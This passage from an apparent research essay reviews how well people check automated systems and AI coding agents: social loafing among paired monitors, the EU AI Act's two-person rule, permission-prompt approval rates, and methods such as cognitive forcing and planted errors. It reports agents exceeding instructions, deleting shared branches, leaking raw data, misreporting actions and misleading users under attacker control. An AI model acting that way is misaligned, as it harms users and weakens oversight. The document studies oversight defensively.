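Skitka's team did not record how often each student looked at the instruments, so having a second student may have helped while each one watched less carefully. In later experiments from 2007 and 2013, led by the Berlin psychologists Domeinski and Manzey, people who believed that a partner was watching the same automated system checked it less than people working alone and were more likely to make omission errors. Neither experiment measured how well the two partners did together.

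Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured this with 36 participants in a simulated chemical plant. Besides ordering chemicals and changing coolant, the participants monitored an automated system that reported the state of each reaction chamber and the action the system would take. To check a report fully, they had to open two readings. The system made 144 reports in about 48 minutes, all correct, although the participants believed it could be wrong. Some participants monitored it alone. Others had a partner behind a partition and knew the researchers would judge only the pair's joint result.

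People working alone fully checked 112 reports on average (78%), and people with a partner checked 85 (59%). Together, the two partners covered 125 reports (87%), counting every report that at least one of them had checked. This was more than one person checked alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

If two people had each checked as many reports as the solo participants did, and had skipped reports independently, together they would have covered about 137. At the lower rate of people with a partner, they would have covered about 119, slightly fewer than the pairs actually did. Partners therefore seem to have skipped different reports, and the pairs fell short of 137 because each person checked less. People working alone checked slightly more as the session went on, while people with a partner checked slightly less, so the pairs' early advantage had almost disappeared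 by the end.

The experiment had too few participants to rule out a modest benefit from a partner. It also measured checks rather than errors caught, because the system never failed. In the experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, which did include failures, each person who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer of them than someone monitoring alone. Together, the pairs did no better than one person, except when participants expected feedback on their own performance.

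A loss of 25% per person removes most of the benefit of adding a second person. If someone working alone would catch 80% of failures, each of two loafing partners would catch 60%, and together they would catch 84% if their misses were independent. Any dependence between their misses could remove the remaining gain.

Adding more people can make a check less reliable. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan in which each extra person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. Suppose one person working alone catches 90% of failures, and each additional person lowers everyone's catch rate by 13.5 percentage points (15% of 90%). If misses are otherwise independent, two people together catch 94.5% of failures, three catch 94.9%, four catch 93.5% and five catch 89.3%, which is less than one person would catch alone. The 15% is an assumption, and people may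 not slacken so steadily, but a firm can't assume that adding a fourth approver improves the check.

### Inspecting parts after a robot

An engineer who reviews an agent's finished work shares the job with a machine instead of a colleague. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested this arrangement with 42 students who searched images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. As in Cymek's experiment with hidden letters, the students could sharpen only a small patch of the image at a time, which let the software record how much of each board they examined.

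One group inspected the boards alone. The other group believed that a robot arm had already inspected them, and saw red marks where it had supposedly found defects. In fact, the robot only moved as if it were inspecting, and the researchers had placed the marks. The marks were perfect for the first 240 images. In the last 80, five of the 24 defects had no mark.

Students working alone found 4.23 of those five defects on average, and students working after the robot found 3.30. Both groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered close to 90% of it. Both also said they had put in a lot of effort and felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working after the robot looked at some defects without noticing them.

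The researchers interpret this as a possible form of social loafing, in which people keep moving the mouse but pay less attention. The rarity of unmarked defects could explain it equally well. The students working alone had found defects throughout the session, while the others had seen 240 images without a single defect that the robot had missed and had less practice at finding defects unaided. The evidence for the difference is also fairly weak. It was significant in the researchers' test, which counted only differences in the direction they predicted, but would fall just short in a test that allowed for either direction.

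If other experiments confirm the result, it will be a problem for anyone who supervises reviewers by timing them, because the students who missed more defects would have looked just as careful in a log of their mouse movements. Other experiments on loafing with machines have had mixed results. In an earlier one that Cymek and colleagues describe, people filling gift bags worked just as fast and accurately with a robot partner as alone. *Idle Minds*, which reports several experiments on teams of people and AI, found that the effect on loafing varied.

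The robot was still useful, even though it apparently made the students worse at checking its work. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, and the students found about three of the five it missed, so together they could have found about 98%. Students working alone found about 80%.

### How one machine can mislead two people

Two colleagues can check each other's work without either knowing the other's answer. Checking independently is harder when both are checking a machine, because its message usually reaches them at the same time. If the aid announces that a gauge is in the red zone, the pilot and copilot are both primed to believe it, and if it announces nothing, both have the same reason to think all is well. Even if they never speak, both start from the machine's answer, so they can make the same error.

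Suppose the programmer and the second engineer each open the database before approving 60% of the agent's commands, and always spot a wrong command when they do. If they choose which commands to check at random and independently, at least one of them opens the database for 84% of the commands. But suppose both skip the lookup whenever the agent describes a command as routine. They then skip the same 40%, and the second engineer catches no errors that the programmer misses, although he does as many lookups as before. This is most dangerous when the agent has misunderstood the task, because it is then likely to describe a harmful command as routine.

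The partners in the 2016 experiment skipped different reports, perhaps because the system never failed and they had little reason to trust one report more than another. An agent's descriptions vary much more, and two engineers who have worked with it for months have probably learned to be less careful when they see the same phrases.

People using the machine can also come to depend on each other. If the first engineer approves the agent's command, the second sees what seem to be two endorsements, the agent's and the engineer's. If the first engineer read only the agent's description, both reflect the agent's opinion, and the second engineer can't easily tell.

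### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers both automation bias and checks by a second person. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, as of 27 July 2026, providers (the companies that supply the systems) must enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard the output and stop the system.

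The two-person rule covers a much smaller group of systems, those for remote biometric identification, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by their faces. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to someone on a list of banned fans, the staff may not turn him away because of the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

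The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate to require two people. In these areas a false match can lead to an arrest or affect an asylum claim, so the exception could remove the second check where an error would do the most harm.

None of this applies yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the requirements for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). According to the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the category that includes remote biometric identification. Systems already in use before then are covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers and public authorities must make systems intended for public authorities comply by 2 August 2030. The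 programmer's firm could not rely on the two-person rule in any case, because deleting customer records does not involve biometric identification.

### Whether awareness and a second person are enough

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They say it is uncertain whether lawmakers considered awareness a sufficient remedy, and warn that providers may only add a notice to the instructions. The students' results give some reason to share this concern, because their training went well beyond a notice and they still followed more than two in five wrong instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the organisation using the system controls much of what causes the bias, such as workload, while the article places the duty to enable awareness on the provider.

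The case for the two-person rule is stronger than the experiment with pairs of students might suggest. In that experiment, the copilots were busy and could not stop the pilot, whereas either of the stadium's two verifiers can block the decision. The verifiers must also check the match "separately", which is closer to the independent double-checks that helped nurses in the 2026 trial. A false match could also lead to a commission error, the kind of error that training reduced. The rule does not catch people the system fails to recognise, but in those cases there is no match to act on.

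But two verifiers who work separately can still be primed by the same machine. They compare two faces because the system has matched them, and the article does not require anyone to hide that from them. According to the Act's explanatory recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, one of the two may even be the person operating the system. False matches are also likely to be hard for anyone to spot, because a system that searches for similar faces will tend to pick out people who look alike. If each verifier wrongly confirms 30% of false matches, the nuclear handbook's formula for high dependence implies that both would confirm 19.5%, still a worthwhile improvement on one person. None of the experiments above tested people comparing faces, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

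Requiring two confirmations also means that more correct matches will be rejected. Laux and Ruschemeier read the Act as more tolerant of people wrongly rejecting a system's output than of people wrongly following it. That preference is probably right for the visitor at the stadium, since turning away an innocent person does more harm than admitting one banned fan. The balance is harder to judge where a missed match could lead to deaths.

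It will be difficult to show whether the two people actually checked. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could review the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. This would expose someone who confirmed each match in two seconds, but it would not have exposed the students who examined whole circuit boards and missed the defects. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the stadium has two trained verifiers, but measuring how many false matches the second one stops would require giving them matches known to be false. Laux and Ruschemeier consider such testing a potential gold standard, but expect lawmakers to be reluctant to require it for every high-risk system.

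## How people approve the actions of AI agents

No law requires a second person to verify the programmer's deletion, so the safety of the customer records depends on how she responds to the permission prompt. The prompt usually shows the command the agent wants to run, with buttons to allow it once, allow such commands from now on, or refuse. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

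### What reading a prompt would take

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. It gives the example of a prompt to approve "python3 setup.py", a command that looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, so a reviewer has to open the script to know what she is approving. Problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without making its effect on the files clear.

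To check the deletion, the programmer would have to find out which database the command connects to, and this may be specified in a settings file instead of the command. She would then have to count the records it selects, look at a few of them and confirm that a recent backup exists. This could easily take five minutes. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, puts the number of such decisions at dozens or hundreds a day. A hundred five-minute checks would take more than eight hours, so she has to guess which prompts to check carefully.

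Some approval requests look harmless even to a reviewer who reads every word. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the reviewer can see the problem only if they know what the agent put into the file several steps earlier.

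### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic reads the 97% as a sign that many users click without reviewing, but the figure can't show this by itself, because most commands are safe. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts. A 97% approval rate could come from a user who refuses 3% of prompts at random, and so catches only 3% of the harmful commands, or from one who refuses every harmful command and a few harmless ones.

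The figure also leaves out commands that run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands through. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is much the same in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. Users presumably write such rules for commands they consider routine, so the remaining prompts should deserve more attention than average.

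Other evidence suggests that people often approve actions just to get rid of the prompt. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 agent users. Only three reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired.

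Claude Code users are much stricter with plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents for approval. A plan is probably easier to judge because it describes the work in ordinary language before the agent has done any of it. But this figure doesn't measure the share of bad plans that users catch either, since they may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, or accept a bad one because it reads well.

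*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people working with an earlier generation of agents on everyday tasks such as booking flights and making credit card payments. People who could edit the plan and the individual steps fixed some errors, but in some tasks they made the plan worse. Their involvement did not help them judge when to trust the result, perhaps because wrong plans also looked plausible.

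### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to measure how often people catch dangerous commands. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

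Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. An automated classifier, a model that checks each command in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's counts also suggest that the testers would have added little to the classifier. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that it let through, so together they and the classifier would have caught 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too.

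Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to explain why the classifier would replace most prompts, so it had an interest in the result. Presentation alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the study's design could have widened it because the testers had no customer records of their own to lose. A developer protecting her own database would probably check more carefully, though this study can't show how much more.

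Other features of the study may have made the testers look better than ordinary users. They knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas agents' real mistakes often resemble sensible work. In an example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on his own machine. A reviewer could easily approve that command because it seems to do what the user asked.

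The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when the command appeared. If it did not, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have included more of the people who clicked fastest. Still, research on long watches for rare errors would predict a decline.

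Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, though such refusals usually cost only time.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for harm and rated how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A grade of 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database. In 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval, the agent caused harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check.

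These users chose how to approve actions, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally relies on the classifier but verifies each of the agent's steps by hand when he works on production infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions carry more opportunities for serious harm, so manual approval could look worse than the classifier even if it worked better.

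The percentages also describe only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may have flagged the two kinds of session for different reasons. Anthropic does not report checking the model's grades against human grades. The tester study is better evidence because the testers and the classifier judged the same commands.

### Why other experiments found higher catch rates

Two independent studies of approval found that people refused far more of the bad requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analysed 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

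The 34 people who decided on every action blocked the seven unnecessary actions 59.6% of the time and allowed the necessary ones 94.1% of the time. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. Most (88%) let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals were hardly mistakes, since a user may welcome a call they did not ask for.

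Fewer prompts did not make people stricter. In a second group, a model let eight routine actions through and showed people the other ten, which included all seven that went too far. This group blocked 53.9% of the seven. A third group first wrote rules for whether the agent could take each kind of action freely, had to ask first, or could never take it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions when the agent asked. They blocked about 40% overall. Yan added people to this group after random assignment ended, so comparisons with it are less reliable.

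In the study by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23 seconds |
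| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33 seconds |

People caught more unsafe requests when they had more to read, but they also needed more time. At 39 seconds each, a hundred prompts a day would take the programmer 65 minutes, and she would refuse about a dozen harmless commands. Even when they had all the facts, people approved about a third of the unsafe requests. The further gain in the last row may be due to chance, since only 20 people read each kind of prompt.

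The rarity of bad requests is a likelier explanation than low stakes alone for why Anthropic's testers caught so few. Each tester saw only one, often after dozens of ordinary prompts, and their main task was coding. Nothing real was at stake in the other two studies either, but bad requests made up 39% and 50% of the total. Yan's participants also read plain-language descriptions instead of commands. People who expect bad requests and can understand them seem to refuse about half or more, but neither condition is typical of everyday work with a coding agent.

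In simulated work tasks, only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed that an agent under an attacker's control was misleading them (Li, Dai and colleagues, *Are You Sure?*, 2026).

### Checking finished work

Many users let the agent work, then check the result themselves. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

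In 65 of the 71 failures, participants did more than run the required checks. But in 23 cases they did something general, such as asking the agent to "check" the code or running the supplied example again. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Neither the supplied example nor a sensible test with a cancelled charge could reveal this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have shown a balance above zero.

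Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases but did not recognise it in five of them. Similarly, some students in the life-support simulation opened the right reading and failed to take it in. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference overstates how much longer they spent looking for it.

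Skill in Python helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Success varied even more between defects, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Experience with agents made no measurable difference.

Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after learning how their first solutions had done. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Seeing the agent visibly fail may also have helped briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The effect would then have faded much faster than in the life-support simulation, where students who had seen an early failure kept checking. However, the 11 cases come from only six people.

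People also have trouble checking agents that use a web browser. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each. In the first, participants asked an agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant believed the agent's log entry that it had put three items in a shopping basket, although the basket held two. In the third study, a new display helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people with the old display.

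In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people watched recordings of a browsing agent and could skip actions they disagreed with. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, supervision helped people avoid manipulative web pages but also narrowed their attention and added mental load.

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Developers who review an agent's code carefully can still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which is not a significant difference. A developer could read every line the agent wrote and still miss a deletion, because it leaves no trace in the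 code.

Developers who knew about problems with agents reported less careful review. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues found a similar gap after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who approve quickly may also see more go wrong, which would explain the gap even if knowing about problems doesn't make people careless. All of these answers are self-reports, and people may not notice how often they skip a check.

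Developers also check agents in ways other than reading the approval prompt. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. For example, a developer who has limited the agent to a test database can skim the prompt with less risk.

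### Who reviews the code that agents write

Software teams usually submit a change as a pull request so that colleagues can review it before merging it. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of these, 61% had no recorded review. Other AI tools did most of the reviewing, and a person reviewed about 16% of all the requests.

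In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people reviewed about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the human-written ones, so the low review rate there was not specific to agents' work. But 26% of people's comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix something, compared with 2% on the human-written ones.

How often other people review a change also varies with who submits it. Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, separated pull requests that an agent submitted from those that a person submitted after working with an agent. Among merged requests, 79% of those from a person working with an agent had no comment or review from anyone else, compared with about 20% of those made without an agent and under 2% of those that an agent submitted alone. Colleagues may assume that the person who used the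 agent has already checked its work, but even then that person is the only reviewer. Gao and colleagues suggest that many of these changes may also have been simple.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), a smaller count, reports a higher rate of human review. It covers 230 merged pull requests by agents from May and June 2026, in public projects that belonged to an organisation or had some following. A person other than the author had reviewed 55.7% of them. The share ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor, but 230 requests are too few to rank six agents reliably.

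When people do review agents' code, they seem to spend somewhat more effort on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. More rounds could mean closer reading or worse code. These counts don't measure how many defects the reviewers found, and the counts from public projects exclude private code, where a mistake like the programmer's would usually happen.

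### Sign-off by a second person

Half of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they required additional human review for high-risk changes. Only 21% relied on another developer to review agents' code, which suggests that fewer involve a colleague routinely. The survey does not show whether the additional reviewer works independently or how many harmful changes the review stops.

Gao and colleagues read a sample of documents from 145 public projects whose files mentioned agents, and found guidance on using agents in only 19. Most of the guidance concerned practical matters such as disclosing the use of AI, though some projects stressed that a person remains responsible.

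The companies Vorwerck describes mostly have the same person look more closely at risky actions. At Garner Health, an engineering manager configured the automated check not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, came closer to a sign-off rule with a prototype that approved routine actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a chat channel for a person to review. He abandoned it when Anthropic released its classifier. Vorwerck gives no figures on what the human reviewers caught.

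The dependence model can give a rough estimate of what sign-off might add, in the absence of a measured effect. Two people who each catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would together catch about 25% if their misses are independent and about 20% if their dependence is high. A second approver who clicks through prompts the way the testers did would add little. The rule would help more if it also gave the second person time to open the database and covered few enough commands to make that practical.

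### How the rates compare with cockpits and wards

The catch rates for agents lie mostly at or below those from aviation and medicine.

| Who checked | What they could catch | Catch rate | How common the errors were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses checking alone in the 2026 trial | Planted drug errors | 66% | More than one chance for every two doses |
| Tower controllers | Wrong read-backs | 63% | About 1 in 290 read-backs |
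| Yan's participants, deciding on every action | Actions beyond the task | 60% | 7 of 18 actions |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, with a short prompt | Unsafe requests | 45% | 6 of 12 requests |
| Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers | Hidden defects in code | 39% | 2 of 6 tasks |
| Airline crews on 60 flights | Deviations in operating the aircraft | 35% | Well under 1% of opportunities |
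| Anthropic's testers | A clearly dangerous command | 14% | One per session |

Controllers and Anthropic's testers both faced rare errors, and the controllers caught a share more than four times as large. But the controllers' task was easier, because they only had to hear whether a pilot repeated the instruction they had just given. The testers had to work out what an unfamiliar command would do. Controllers also have years of training and listen to read-backs as part of their job, while the testers saw the prompts as interruptions to their work.

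The time available differs as well. In the Sydney hospital, a double-check took 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, while Yan's participants decided in about eight seconds. A nurse would catch fewer errors in eight seconds, and a programmer would probably catch more by spending six minutes on each command.

The studies define a catch differently. Airline crews got credit even if they noticed a wrong setting minutes later, when its effects had begun to show. Anthropic's testers got credit only for refusing the command before it ran, which is the right standard for an agent whose actions may be irreversible. Dissanayake's participants had to find and repair the defect.

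Most of the studies of agents also used errors that the researchers planted, so the catch rates depend heavily on which errors they chose. Among Dissanayake's tasks alone, the catch rate ranged from 8% to 75%, a wider spread than between the top and bottom of the table. Comparisons within a study, such as the rise from 45% to 68% when Hossain's volunteers saw the user's instruction and the full log, are more reliable.

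## Methods for making checks more effective

Hossain and colleagues showed reviewers more facts. Designers can also change what reviewers must do before approving a request, how many requests they receive, and who or what else checks those requests. Researchers have tested versions of five such methods, mostly on tasks other than supervising agents.

### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

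To avoid priming the reviewer, the software can ask for her own answer before showing her the agent's, then let her change her mind. This is an example of what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can continue. In milder versions, people have to wait for the machine's answer or click to see it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested all three versions of the forcing function in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. When it was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. People given a forcing function chose the AI's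 wrong ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time. The three versions did not differ significantly.

People who had no AI chose the right ingredient in 49% of the same meals, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. Across all meals, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). These averages imply that people with forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. That trade-off is good for checks on deleting customer records, where a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong refusal, but poor where both errors do equal harm.

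Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A firm whose programmers vote on an approval screen may therefore end up with one that lets more errors through.

Forcing methods don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, and three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. The methods did worst with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. People may also abandon a correct answer after committing to it. The doctors in the dermatology study answered every question alone first, but still abandoned 23 correct answers after seeing the language model's.

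Radiologists use a stricter form of the method, in which the first reader never sees the machine's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram this way. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. This worked better than conventional reading, but it added a third reader, so the study can't show how much the blind reading contributed. EDITH, a British trial that began in November 2026, may help to answer that. According to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, the AI assesses the images before the specialists in one group and after them in another.

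The drawback is that the reviewer repeats some of the machine's work. If the programmer had to write her own deletion command before seeing the agent's, she would have little use for the agent. But she can say in a few seconds how many accounts she expects the command to delete.

### Asking for a value or a reason

With this method, the "Approve" button stays inactive until the reviewer types in a fact about the action or answers a question about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions of this kind on 214 people. For each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews, participants judged whether an AI's plan and the draft based on it were ready to use. Three of the five plans had a planted flaw, such as a missing step.

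One group only clicked "Proceed" before giving a final judgement. Another had to choose a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed when it included that step. A third had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed, and a fourth answered both questions. People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed plans least often, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group that only clicked "Proceed". Answering both questions brought no significant gain either.

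A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, seems to contradict the first. It reverses the raw ranking of the groups by accuracy, moving the assumptions group from first to last. It also shows flawed plans as easier to judge than sound ones, the opposite of the raw figures. The most likely explanation is that the model predicted the odds of a wrong judgement and the paper reports them as the odds of a right one. In that case, the assumptions question more than halved the odds of a wrong judgement compared with clicking "Proceed". If the paper's description is correct, the question made people less accurate. Until someone settles this, the experiment only weakly supports asking reviewers for reasons.

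Participants again misjudged what helped them. They rated the "what if" question as more helpful, although the people who answered it accepted the most flawed plans.

No study seems to have directly tested asking for a value, such as the number of records, with AI agents, so the best support is indirect. The chemotherapy nurses who had to copy settings from a pump's screen caught 80% to 90% of the wrong settings. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. Checking a record count easily meets that condition, but working out what an agent assumed may take as long as planning the work oneself.

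Both versions fail when people answer without thinking. Ghosh and colleagues accepted any answer to their questions, so a participant in a hurry could pick the first option. The assumptions question did not measurably add to people's workload, but they answered it for only five tasks in about an hour. A programmer who saw it a hundred times a day would soon have a stock answer. An advantage of asking for a value is that software can compare the answer with the true one.

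### Planting known errors

Airport security screeners rarely see real weapons, so their ordinary work gives them almost no practice at finding weapons and no feedback. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) describe the usual remedy, in which the X-ray system inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The system then shows the screener whether they found it and records the result. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who find too few of these images to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

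Planting errors can also improve detection directly. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a rare T or O among similar letters. In one experiment, 32 students found 68.0% of the real targets in an ordinary session and 75.6% when the researchers mixed in extra displays that contained a target and came with feedback. False alarms did not rise significantly. Further tests suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone.

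However, students only got better at finding the kinds of target that the researchers planted. When every planted display contained the same letter, students found more of that letter but no more of the other. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often but did not look at more shapes in total, which may explain the result. A firm that plants only wrong-database errors therefore probably won't make its programmers better at noticing a missing backup.

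Checking planted errors also takes time that could be spent on a second review. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested both uses of that time. In one arrangement, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved went to extra images that always contained a target, about seven for every ten real images. In the experiment with the more realistic images, people with planted targets found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, so they were no better at distinguishing images with targets from images without them. Chen and Howe had hoped to justify a clinical trial but concluded that they could not recommend one. Each experiment had only seven pairs of searchers, so it could have missed a modest advantage. Planting errors may still be better than using a lone reviewer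 without them, which is the comparison Becker and colleagues made.

The planted errors must also look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. After adjusting for how they had sampled the images, the researchers found that 34% looked wrong in some way. For example, a weapon might pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. Screeners at this airport found 88% of planted items, but they may find a smaller share of real weapons, because some may have learned to spot the fakes.

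A firm could safely plant errors in an agent's work by changing only the text of a prompt, as Anthropic did with its paid testers. Anthropic's study did not test whether planting errors regularly would make people more careful. A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. If a programmer catches 14 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so a firm would do better to pool the results of a whole team.

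### Keeping review for the actions that matter

A firm can also decide which actions are irreversible or costly, and have software allow the rest without asking anyone. Anthropic does this with the classifier that caught 89% of the planted commands. The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When it blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for manual approval.

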